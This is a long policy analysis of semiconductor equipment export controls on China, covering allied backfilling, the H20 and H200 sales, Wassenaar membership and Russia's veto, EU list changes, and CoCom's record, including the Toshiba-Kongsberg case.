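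The best evidence of backfilling comes from sales to Chinese companies that were already on an American restricted list at the time of the sale. The three American toolmakers' combined sales to such companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The lists grew over this period, which would inflate the figures for every supplier, but the American figure still fell. A second comparison by the House Select Committee on the CCP avoids this problem by counting every company that was on a list by February 2025, even if the sale came before the listing. On that measure, two of the American firms earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from these companies, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19%. Counting only sales made after a listing, the shares fall to 2% for the American firms and 9% for ASML and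 Tokyo Electron. The two groups had much the same customers before Washington listed them, and it was mainly the American firms that stopped selling to them afterward.

American sales to listed companies fell by about $1 billion, while allied sales rose by at least $2.8 billion, so lost American orders could account for only about a third of the allied increase. The true fraction may be higher, because American sales would presumably have grown without the controls. ASML has no American competitor in its main business, lithography. The committee is more concerned about Tokyo Electron, which sells etching, deposition and cleaning tools that compete directly with American ones. Its $1.23 billion is probably close to the upper limit for this kind of backfilling in 2024, and equals about 3% of what China spent with the five firms.

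American firms may also have done some backfilling. Lam's revenue from companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its revenue from companies that Washington listed later rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that the new customers were taking over the role of the old ones. It does not allege that any toolmaker broke the law.

Customs data would miss most of this because they record where a machine was shipped from, and American companies increasingly ship from elsewhere. CSIS found that the three American firms' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times exports from the United States in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that firms had originally moved shipments abroad to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that direct Chinese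 imports from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia $3.4 billion. Yet the three American firms earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to TrendForce. The imports from Singapore and Malaysia therefore came largely from the same American companies, not from foreign suppliers replacing them.

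### Servicing and parts

A lithography machine needs spare parts and regular maintenance for as long as it runs, so a supplier can still affect a machine it sold years ago. The American limits on support for advanced chipmaking in China cover this work, and as of October 2025 no ally had an equally broad rule. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites news reports of a significant upgrade to ASML's repair centre in Beijing. ASML applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers linked to Huawei, and the US government had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. ASML could still supply most parts and services from the Netherlands, generally without American approval.

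The committee's $38 billion figure includes services but does not list them separately, so the value of servicing at restricted factories is unknown. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous industry blog, cites an estimate of 350 advanced ASML machines operating in China. New limits on sales would leave all of them running. The Senate version of the MATCH Act, a bill to impose American limits on allies that do not adopt them, would also cut off servicing for the installed machines.

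### Why the partners moved, and where they stopped

Dutch ministers have justified each step on security grounds. The 2024 announcement says that advanced chips can play a key role in military applications, and that the country's "unique, leading position" brings responsibilities. Park writes that Washington persuaded Japan to act in 2023 after Japanese equipment exports to China surged, although some Japanese policymakers and executives worried about provoking Beijing and hurting firms that depended on Chinese customers. The December 2024 exemption gave both governments another reason to keep their own controls, which spared their companies from American ones.

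The controls stopped at roughly the point where lost sales would have been hardest to replace. If ASML cannot sell an advanced machine in China, the demand for advanced chips remains and someone else builds the factory. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2022 that excluding China from growth would not change the company's picture for 2030 very much. Sales of equipment for ordinary chips are harder to replace, because CSIS notes that many companies outside China are wary of building such factories when they expect Chinese overcapacity. A toolmaker that loses a Chinese order may therefore not find another. In the earlier model, S is small for the most advanced machines and large for the rest.

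The Dutch government also has a narrower view of what is worth denying. On November 26, 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act went "too far", partly because it covered technology that cannot be used to make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). He also objected to foreign measures that undermine Dutch sovereignty in national security. He said ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has since raised concerns about the bill, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026). The Dutch government blocked EUV sales in 2019 and extended its control list twice after 2023, so it seems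 to support denial, but only for some machines.

Fear of retaliation has the same effect. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let it forbid foreign companies operating there from complying with "unjustified" extraterritorial laws. ASML could then break Chinese law by obeying an American rule. Just Security argues that matching national controls would remove China's grounds for using these regulations, because the American rule would no longer be needed. That may be legally correct, but China has other ways to punish a country whose controls it dislikes.

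Limited legal powers help to explain the remaining differences over servicing and named buyers, but not the choice of machines.

### Washington's own exceptions

The United States has also approved sales that its controls were meant to prevent. After putting SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it reviewed most equipment for the company case by case. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licensing records for two toolmakers, which made 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The US government approved 149 of these and denied 27. The equipment was very probably not for advanced chips, but Dutch officials could make the same defence of many of ASML's sales.

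The exceptions for AI chips have drawn more attention. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia designed to stay below the American limits. In July it said it would approve the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump cleared the much stronger H200, and the Commerce Department later approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

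Few of the chips arrived, mainly because Beijing limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import some. Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong,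 waiting for Chinese approval.

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The government also collected its 25% tariff on the chips. There is also a respectable case for treating chips and chipmaking machines differently, because a processor is out of date within a few years, whereas a lithography machine lets China make its own chips.

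Beijing has left 600,000 H200 processors in warehouses while Chinese companies are short of computing power. This weakens the argument about dependence, because it shows that the government does not intend to stay dependent on these chips. The sales would also have been large by Chinese standards, at three times the number of AI chips that American officials thought Huawei could make in 2025.

Park argues that reported disagreements within the administration over the H20 cast doubt on its commitment to the controls, which would give allies less reason to hold back. There is little direct evidence of that effect. Both Dutch extensions came before the H20 reversal, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. In his reported remarks in November 2026, Sjoerdsma objected to American overreach and the choice of machines, but not to the H20 or H200 sales. The exceptions have probably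 done more to give reluctant allies an argument than to change their minds. Even so, Washington gained little from them beyond one good quarter for Nvidia and some tariff revenue.

### The effect on Chinese chip output

China makes few AI chips compared with the United States. American officials estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 in 2025, when American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million in the United States alone. Huawei's total would be about 1.4% of that number, and many of the American chips were two to four times as powerful. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the American think tank IAPS, projects that Chinese output in 2026 will be 1–2% of that of US companies and attributes much of the difference to the equipment controls. China's capacity for advanced logic chips has also grown slowly since 2020, while its share of ordinary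 chip production, where equipment is mostly unrestricted, has kept rising. This contrast is probably the best evidence that the controls work, although advanced chips are also harder to make.

The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a much higher estimate of 800,000 of Huawei's best processors in 2025. The estimate assumes that Huawei could draw on a stockpile of foreign-made components, and that output would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory remained scarce. If so, memory was the tightest constraint, and the limits on lithography only partly explain why Huawei didn't make more.

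The main counterargument is that controls have pushed China to replace foreign suppliers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds limited progress towards the controls' goals and a clear acceleration of Chinese self-reliance. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* blames controls that bound only American firms. Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2023 range from 10% to 15%, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* puts the share above 30% by 2025. These figures may rest on different methods, but the increase is hard to dispute.

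It is less clear how much of this the controls caused. China set targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, well before the modern controls. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to the memory maker YMTC, it had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American technology. Gregory Allen of CSIS also found that research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He concludes that the controls increased China's desire for its own equipment while making foreign help harder to get.

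China has made the least progress in lithography. Its 2015 plan called for domestic immersion machines by 2025, but by October 2025 it had only a prototype, which SMIC was reportedly testing, and no commercially viable machine. It has never received an EUV machine, and ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to bring that technology to market. The case for controls is therefore strongest for EUV, which a single supplier withheld from the start. It is weaker for immersion machines because China bought so many while the three governments were still aligning their rules.

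## How countries join a control regime and agree its list

In March 2023, the Dutch government announced controls on chipmaking equipment and planned to propose them for the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list. The trade minister thought agreement unlikely and warned that Russia might block the proposal, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*. Russia has a veto, as every member does, and the other members have no way to remove Russia. Both facts follow from the Arrangement's founding text, which 33 governments agreed in July 1996.

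### Applying for a seat

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the Initial Elements, appears in its *Basic Documents* (2015). Membership is open to any country that meets the criteria, but admission also requires a consensus of the existing members, so even an applicant that does well on every criterion has no right to join. Members weigh whether the applicant makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, and whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls. They also consider its record on non-proliferation treaties, its adherence to the other regimes' lists, and whether its export controls are "fully effective".

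Guidelines from 2014, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), suggest that an applicant government's dossier describe which controlled goods its firms make, how many export licences it has issued and for which destinations, and whether such goods pass through its ports on their way elsewhere. They also suggest explaining how the government copies list changes into national law, how its officials judge the risk of diversion, and what penalties violators face. The members then decide "at their discretion". Neither text sets a deadline for an answer or requires an objector to give reasons.

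Russia joined without going through this procedure. The former CoCom members and six countries that had cooperated with them welcomed Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia in September 1995, while they were still negotiating the arrangement. Only nine countries have joined since 1996, most recently India in December 2017.

Montenegro has been trying to join the Wassenaar Arrangement for about ten years. Its government believes it has met all the formal conditions and says that Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time", according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Russian embassy did not answer a request for comment. Relations between the two countries have been poor since Montenegro moved to join NATO. The European Commission treats Wassenaar membership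 as one of Montenegro's tasks for joining the EU, and its latest report found no progress, so a Russian veto counts against Montenegro's record as an EU candidate. The Commission also reports that one Wassenaar member, which it does not name, has blocked Albania.

The veto has probably not weakened the controls much. A military analyst quoted in the same article says Montenegro already works in line with the arrangement and publishes better export reports than some other countries.

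### Why the others cannot expel Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement's Initial Elements contain no clause on suspending or expelling a member. The members could add one, but every decision requires consensus, so Russia would have to agree to the rule and then to its own removal. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* warns that even trying to remove Russia could alienate other members and leave a "minus several" arrangement.

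Members could adopt majority voting only by consensus, and it might not work well anyway. The European Studies Unit's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024) describes an October 2023 meeting on the regimes' future, where officials, academics and industry representatives expected governments to be less willing to carry out decisions that a majority had imposed on them. The regimes are voluntary, so no one can force outvoted governments to comply, and majority votes would mostly add items to the control list that those governments would ignore.

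The other 41 members could still resign together and start again. The end of CoCom is a partial precedent. When it closed, its members agreed to keep using its lists under national law until a successor was ready, and the new lists took effect only in November 1996. Common controls can therefore survive for a while without an organisation. But CoCom's members all agreed to close it, and most of them were close allies. Persuading India, Turkey, South Africa and Mexico to resign over Russia would be much harder.

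### Following the rules from outside

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also requires consensus to admit a member, after talks with the chair and visits to the applicant's capital by representatives of four members, as MTCR's *Membership* describes. Since 2014, countries that cannot join or do not want to have been able to become recognised "adherents" instead. An adherent's government notifies the regime in writing that it controls everything on the missile list and will adopt any later changes, according to a statement Murphy (2021) posted on the regime's website. In return, adherents receive briefings on list changes and invitations to technical meetings. They can also meet the chair and see some of the presentations given to licensing and enforcement experts.

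Adherents to the Missile Technology Control Regime promise to follow its future rules but have no vote on them. Perhaps for that reason, only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia have formally adhered. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* adds that Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia have adhered less formally. Cyprus made its declaration in 2023, when the members could not agree even on a public statement after their annual meeting, so countries can apparently still adhere during a deadlock.

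Wassenaar has neither adherents nor observers. It publishes its lists and briefs non-members on changes, and nearly 20 of them attended a briefing in 2023. An adherent status would at least give Montenegro some recognition for the controls it already applies, but members would have to create it by consensus, so Russia would have to agree.

### Why members stay

Membership gives a government a say over the list, which matters to any country whose firms make the goods on it. Members also receive confidential information about suspicious buyers, procurement networks and smuggling routes, and reports of licences that other members have refused.

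Some governments also value membership as a sign of trustworthiness. Croatia's foreign ministry told Radio Free Europe that membership shows a country has a developed and reliable control system. The practical benefit is hard to measure. Members have no right to buy controlled goods from one another, although a good record may help when another government considers a licence application.

These benefits are modest, but members also commit to little. They remain free to approve sales, even ones that another member has refused. The EUV machine that SMIC ordered from ASML in 2018 was already on the Wassenaar list, according to the South China Morning Post's *Will China join or kill this 30-year-old weapon control club?* (2026), yet it took American pressure to stop the sale. Russia and Ukraine commit to even less, since a footnote to the founding text, as it stood in 2015, records that both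 regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help them select goods. In terms of the earlier model, a member gives up no sales by joining, so it has nothing to gain by leaving.

Russia has more specific reasons. CSIS, drawing on earlier work, writes that Moscow sees membership as a way to keep its international status, to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it" and to veto proposals that would hurt its interests. Members also have to report refusals and transfers only when the buyer is in a non-member country, so a government that turns down a Russian buyer has no duty under the arrangement to tell the others. This advantage has probably shrunk since 2022, because sanctions have made most such refusals predictable.

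### Whether China should join

The Wassenaar Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary in 2026 revived an old argument about Chinese membership. In June, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggested that members might review China's pending applications to Wassenaar, the MTCR and the Australia Group. But a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied" to Wassenaar. The newspaper reported that China applied unsuccessfully to the MTCR in 2004 and held five rounds of dialogue with Wassenaar, which ended in 2008. Later writers may have mistaken that dialogue for an application.

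Bromley and Maletta hope that including China would encourage it to bring its controls, such as those on critical minerals, back towards the agreed lists. They admit that this would be very difficult now. There is also a technical argument for including China. When members decide whether to list an item, they consider its foreign availability, meaning whether countries outside the regime can supply it. As Chinese firms make more advanced goods, more listed items will fail this criterion.

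China has already copied some Wassenaar entries, including ones for drones, into its own law. But its foreign ministry has accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the regimes into a new CoCom, and American and Japanese officials may see admitting China as a political victory for Beijing. Members have disagreed about China for decades. William Reinsch, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, was in charge of US export controls in 2000, when he told the Senate that several members saw China as a market and wanted it to join.

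For AI hardware, the case for admitting China is weak. China would gain a veto over listing the chips and machines that the United States wants to deny it. Members would also no longer have to tell each other when they refused a Chinese buyer, which is the information a coalition of suppliers most needs.

### From a proposal to the list

Suppose the Netherlands wants to add a machine that deposits very thin films on silicon to the regime's list. Dutch officials first draft an entry with technical thresholds. They then have to convince the other members that the machine matters militarily, that governments can control its export effectively, and that buyers cannot get one elsewhere.

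The Experts Group, technical specialists from the member governments, then works on the wording and the numerical thresholds. A threshold that is too broad covers tools used in ordinary factories, while one that is too narrow lets a manufacturer escape the control by slightly changing its design. If the experts agree, the proposal goes to the plenary, the members' annual meeting, usually held in early December. Once the plenary adopts the entry, governments write it into national law.

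Every decision within the arrangement requires consensus, so a single expert's objection can block a proposal before it reaches the plenary. The sponsor can try again, but the plenary meets only once a year, so an objection usually delays a proposal by at least twelve months. CSIS estimates that adding a technology can take up to three years.

Technical problems, as well as politics, cause delay. The European Studies Unit's account mentions the difficulty of defining controls on quantum computing and cyber-surveillance. Technology can also change during negotiations, so that an entry is partly out of date when members adopt it.

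### What has failed since 2022

Deliberations are secret, so there is no official list of failed proposals. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies, citing a public interview with Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. They also say that members had discussed controls on key emerging technologies for several years without agreeing. Bromley and Maletta write that several major proposals have failed since 2022, and that members had discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

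The evidence is thinner for AI hardware. The Netherlands' plan to propose adding chipmaking equipment to the list is public, but details of any vote or objection are not. It is also unclear whether a government formally proposed adding AI processors and Russia objected. The best clue is the controls that members later adopted on their own. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook attributes the failure of several list additions to a Russian veto, and says that this led a growing number of states and the EU to control items first proposed and discussed in Wassenaar.

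Russia does allow some changes. In 2023, members added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others. Members also removed from the list some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. On applications for membership, the statement says only that members "reviewed the progress".

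The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026. The chair issued statements on the last day of the 2023 and 2025 plenaries, but none on the 2026 outcome appeared to be public by December 5.

### Matching lists outside the regime

Governments that wanted to control the blocked items began listing them under their own laws. Matching controls that a chosen group of countries adopts outside the consensus of a larger regime are called plurilateral controls. The table gives the main steps, based on the European Studies Unit for 2023 and CSIS for 2024.

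| Date | Government | Technologies covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2023 | Spain | Quantum computing and additive manufacturing, among others |
| June 23, 2023 | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| February 2, 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| March 11, 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| June 19, 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
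| July 1, 2024 | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| September 6, 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, the newest transistor design, additive manufacturing |
| September 8, 2024 | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| October 3, 2024 | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

The American rule included a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. By November 2024 eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls, though not all of them covered all 24 technologies in the rule. A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that American, European, British and Japanese controls on quantum technology are largely harmonised but legally separate, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026).

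Separate national lists created a loophole in the EU, where goods move freely between member states. A firm in a country that controlled quantum computers could send one to a country that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, raised this problem in 2024 when he argued for a uniform list. EU law lets one member state require licences for goods on another's national list, and the Commission publishes a compilation of these lists for that purpose, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. This is only a partial remedy, because each government chooses whether to use it.

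### How the EU changed its common list

In March 2025, the CSIS comparison of allied laws found that the EU as a body still could not control items that no regime had listed. Within months, the Commission found a way to control such items.

The European Commission's power to update the common list is tied to commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. Until 2025, the Commission had used this power only for items that the regimes themselves had agreed. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on May 23, 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient, although Wassenaar itself had made no decision. This is a generous reading of the law, not least because one of the member states, Cyprus,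 does not belong to Wassenaar.

The Commission adopted the new list on September 8, 2025, and it took effect on November 15. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the items without regime approval have their own "500" series of entry numbers. These items include quantum computers and their cooling systems, and equipment for lithography, etching and atomic layer deposition. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

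The 2025 list also covered some advanced computing chips. The European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives the example of field programmable logic devices, which buyers can configure for their own purposes. The next update added chips with one or more digital processing units, a description that would fit AI processors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It also added equipment for cleaning single wafers and equipment for EUV masks, the plates that carry the patterns lithography machines project onto silicon. These rules took effect on November 20, 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), more than four years after the first American controls on AI chips.

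The EU's route avoids the Russian veto, but it is still fairly slow. The first common EU list came almost two and a half years after the Spanish one, close to the three years Wassenaar can take. The Commission also relied on a commitment from every member state, so a single EU government could presumably have held up the change. Even so, 26 of Wassenaar's 42 members are EU countries, and one regulation now makes them all require licences for the same goods.

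### Proceeding as "Wassenaar minus one"

In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed "Wassenaar minus one", in which members would either exclude Russia or carry on without it. Since they cannot exclude Russia, the practical version is for the other members to adopt the controls they would have agreed without it. VDMA, a German and European association of machinery makers, asked members to do this with proposals they had already discussed. Two Swedish industry associations preferred a separate EU regime.

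Bromley and Maletta argue that the existing regimes are still worth keeping. Many non-members base their laws on the regimes' lists, so replacing Wassenaar could unsettle controls in those countries too. The regimes also draw legitimacy from rules that apply to all destinations, and a group formed against China would find it harder to claim that legitimacy. Although the members could not agree to list quantum computers or semiconductor technologies, their discussions gave governments a basis for the national and EU controls that followed.

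The last argument is the most persuasive. A dozen governments could hardly have adopted such similar entries in 2023 and 2024 if their experts had not already worked on them together. But Russian officials can follow the same discussions and learn early what other members want to control. Bromley and Maletta also take the lack of support for alternatives as evidence that the regimes play a unique role. This is less convincing, because new international organisations are hard to set up, and governments may keep a weak one only to avoid spending years replacing it.

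The participants in the October 2023 meeting disagreed about small groups of key suppliers. Some thought these groups were the most likely future, since the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had in effect already formed one for semiconductors. Such groups are quick and need few resources. Others rated them the least desirable option for non-proliferation because they would fragment the rules and provoke countermeasures.

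Removing Russia from the regime, the "minus one" option, would do only a limited amount to control AI chips. It would probably speed up additions to the list, but a listing only requires a government to consider a licence. The 41 remaining members would still have no common policy on what to sell to China, and their founding text would still rule out controls against any particular state. CSIS reports that European allies are wary of controls that explicitly target China. The American, Japanese and Dutch governments would therefore have needed a separate understanding on chipmaking equipment even if Russia had never joined.

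The absence of the United States may now harm the Wassenaar Arrangement as much as Russia's veto does. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut staff-level contact with foreign governments. The technical work depends on people who know the products, and many of the relevant companies are American. If American experts stop attending, other governments will have less reason to expect the texts they draft in Vienna to match American rules.

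The most sensible course is probably to keep using Wassenaar to draft controls and to adopt those Russia does not object to, and to adopt the rest through national and EU law. Governments already do roughly this. The main weakness is that Wassenaar's reporting duties cover only items on its own list. If a member refuses to license a quantum computer that only national lists cover, it has no duty under the arrangement to tell the other members.

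## How regimes check compliance without an enforcer

An export control regime has no inspectors, so member governments depend mostly on what the others tell them. In CoCom, a government had to ask the other members before making a sensitive sale, and any of them could say no. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government decides alone and reports some of its decisions afterwards. CoCom's rules were much stricter, but its members still supplied the Soviet Union with controlled machines, sometimes with the committee's permission and sometimes without its knowledge.

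### How CoCom reviewed a sale

The committee's say over a sale depended on how advanced the item was. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 study, describes five levels.

| Level | What the exporting government had to do |
|---|---|
| General embargo | Get every member's approval for an exception |
| Favourable consideration | Submit each case; members looked kindly on sales that met stated conditions |
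| "45-day" procedure | Submit a product once; members decided within 45 days whether to approve it as a category |
| Notification | Tell CoCom 30 days before shipment, without needing its approval |
| Administrative exception | Decide alone and send in monthly statistics, usually after the fact |

If a West German firm wanted to sell Czechoslovakia a machine covered by the general embargo, the West German government sent the request to Paris, where the other members had eight weeks to ask questions. Approval required consensus, which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains meant only that nobody dissented. One objection was enough to stop the sale, and the West German government was then supposed to refuse the licence.

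CoCom's veto favoured restraint, at least for items already on the list. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom stopped granting the Soviet Union exceptions to the general embargo but continued to grant them for Eastern Europe. In Wassenaar, a member can veto adding an item to the list but cannot veto a sale.

A veto over other countries' exports also caused suspicion. Wrubel (1989) notes in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* that Washington was slow to handle its partners' requests, and that they suspected it of using the delays to give American firms a commercial advantage.

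CoCom's main weakness was that each government decided whether to bring a sale to the committee. In 1976 an American manufacturer, the Cyril Bath Company, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get such presses from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French firms had exported the machines without CoCom's approval, but France never admitted it, so the committee rejected the American request. Cyril Bath lost the sale even though its government had followed the procedure, and the Soviet Union still got its presses.

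The committee had few means of finding out such things itself. In 1987 Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, put its permanent staff at about a dozen (other accounts say about 30) and its annual budget at roughly $500,000. Until 1976 it had no computer system, military advisers or capacity for intelligence work. It did use paperwork to guard against diversion. The buyer's government certified the import, later verified delivery, and promised that the goods would not leave again without its approval. This helped somewhat when goods passed through a friendly country, but not when a firm lied about what it was shipping to Leningrad.

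### Exceptions in the thousands

Members could ask for an exception if a controlled item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that during the détente of the 1970s they asked so often that exceptions ran into the thousands a year. The United States made many of the requests. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, so did its partners, and some members ignored the committee altogether.

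The number of exceptions is an ambiguous measure of discipline, because it shows both that the embargo let many goods through and that governments were still asking permission. A list that was too long would also produce many harmless requests, and Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada argued for years that CoCom would be more credible if it dropped items that anyone could buy. Unreported sales did more damage, because the other members could not object to them and could only guess how many there were.

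### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known unreported sale began when John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to the KGB, revealed that American forces could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. In early 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, sought machine tools that could cut quieter propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine. The electronics group Toshiba owned 50.8% of Toshiba Machine, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Toshiba Machine used its regular export broker, C. Itoh, to avoid making Japanese licensing officials suspicious.

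The parties negotiated five contracts in 1981. The Soviet buyers ordered four large milling machines with five years of service and spare parts. Toshiba's catalogue model for this work, the MBP-110, cost $4–5 million. It could move its cutting tools along nine independently controlled axes, which allowed it to shape very complex propeller blades. Kongsberg Trade, a division of the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, supplied the computers that guided the machines. Two of the contracts covered Wako Koeki's finder's fee.

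To get their export licences, the companies declared that the machines had only two axes and were for civilian use in Leningrad. CoCom's limits allowed two-axis machines, so no exception request went to the other members, who could have vetoed it. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, did not question the application, although the model Toshiba named was not in the company's sales brochures. Japanese newspapers later reported on a memo suggesting that MITI staff had advised the company how to get around the rules. Over about 18 months, engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. By then Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviets four more propeller-making machines, with five axes each.

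Sources disagree about how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened in December 1985 to reveal it unless someone paid him, and that he wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. Lind and Mastanduno say that American analysts noticed unexpectedly advanced propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987, and that an investigation led back to the two companies. King's College London suggests that the case may have been discovered in more than one way. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper on April 27, 1987. In every account, CoCom's own procedures did not catch the sale, and at least four years passed between the contracts and the first warning.

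Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government later explained that those machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been "in vogue", and that CoCom "did not work very well". This is the clearest case in CoCom's history of the problem in the earlier model, where a supplier stops holding back once it believes a rival is selling. It also shows why secrecy is so harmful, since Toshiba knew about the French sales but the governments that might have complained to France apparently did not, or chose to say nothing. Wrubel writes that before 1987 Washington overlooked its allies' evasions for fear that pressure would break up the committee.

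### How much harm the sale did

One Pentagon official estimated that the machines saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years to make up for it. At catalogue prices, four machines would have brought in at most $20 million. If that estimate is even roughly right, the sale cost the alliance more than a thousand times what the sellers earned.

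That figure is doubtful. Another estimate was only that modifying American detection equipment could cost more than $10 billion, and Japan disputed the American view of the damage. The Soviet Union had also made advances in submarine design on its own. American officials changed their minds about which machines mattered, and by June 1987 they believed that the Soviets had used the five-axis machines of 1984 for submarine propellers and the more famous nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers.

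### What Japan, Norway and the United States did

Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, as did the president of Toshiba Machine and three other executives, and the police arrested two employees. The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from trade with the Soviet bloc for a year and C. Itoh from exporting machine tools there for three months. Wako Koeki, which had arranged the deal, got a letter of reprimand. The government raised the maximum prison term for breaking CoCom rules from three years to five, and MITI planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80.

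Norway closed Kongsberg Trade, charged its manager with giving false information to licensing officials, and began reviewing every export licence Kongsberg had received since 1970. The government proposed a law that would raise penalties and give prosecutors ten years instead of two to bring a case. The two-year limit was an obstacle because the contracts were more than five years old. Norway also planned to enlarge its licensing staff of six by about half, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had a staff of 488.

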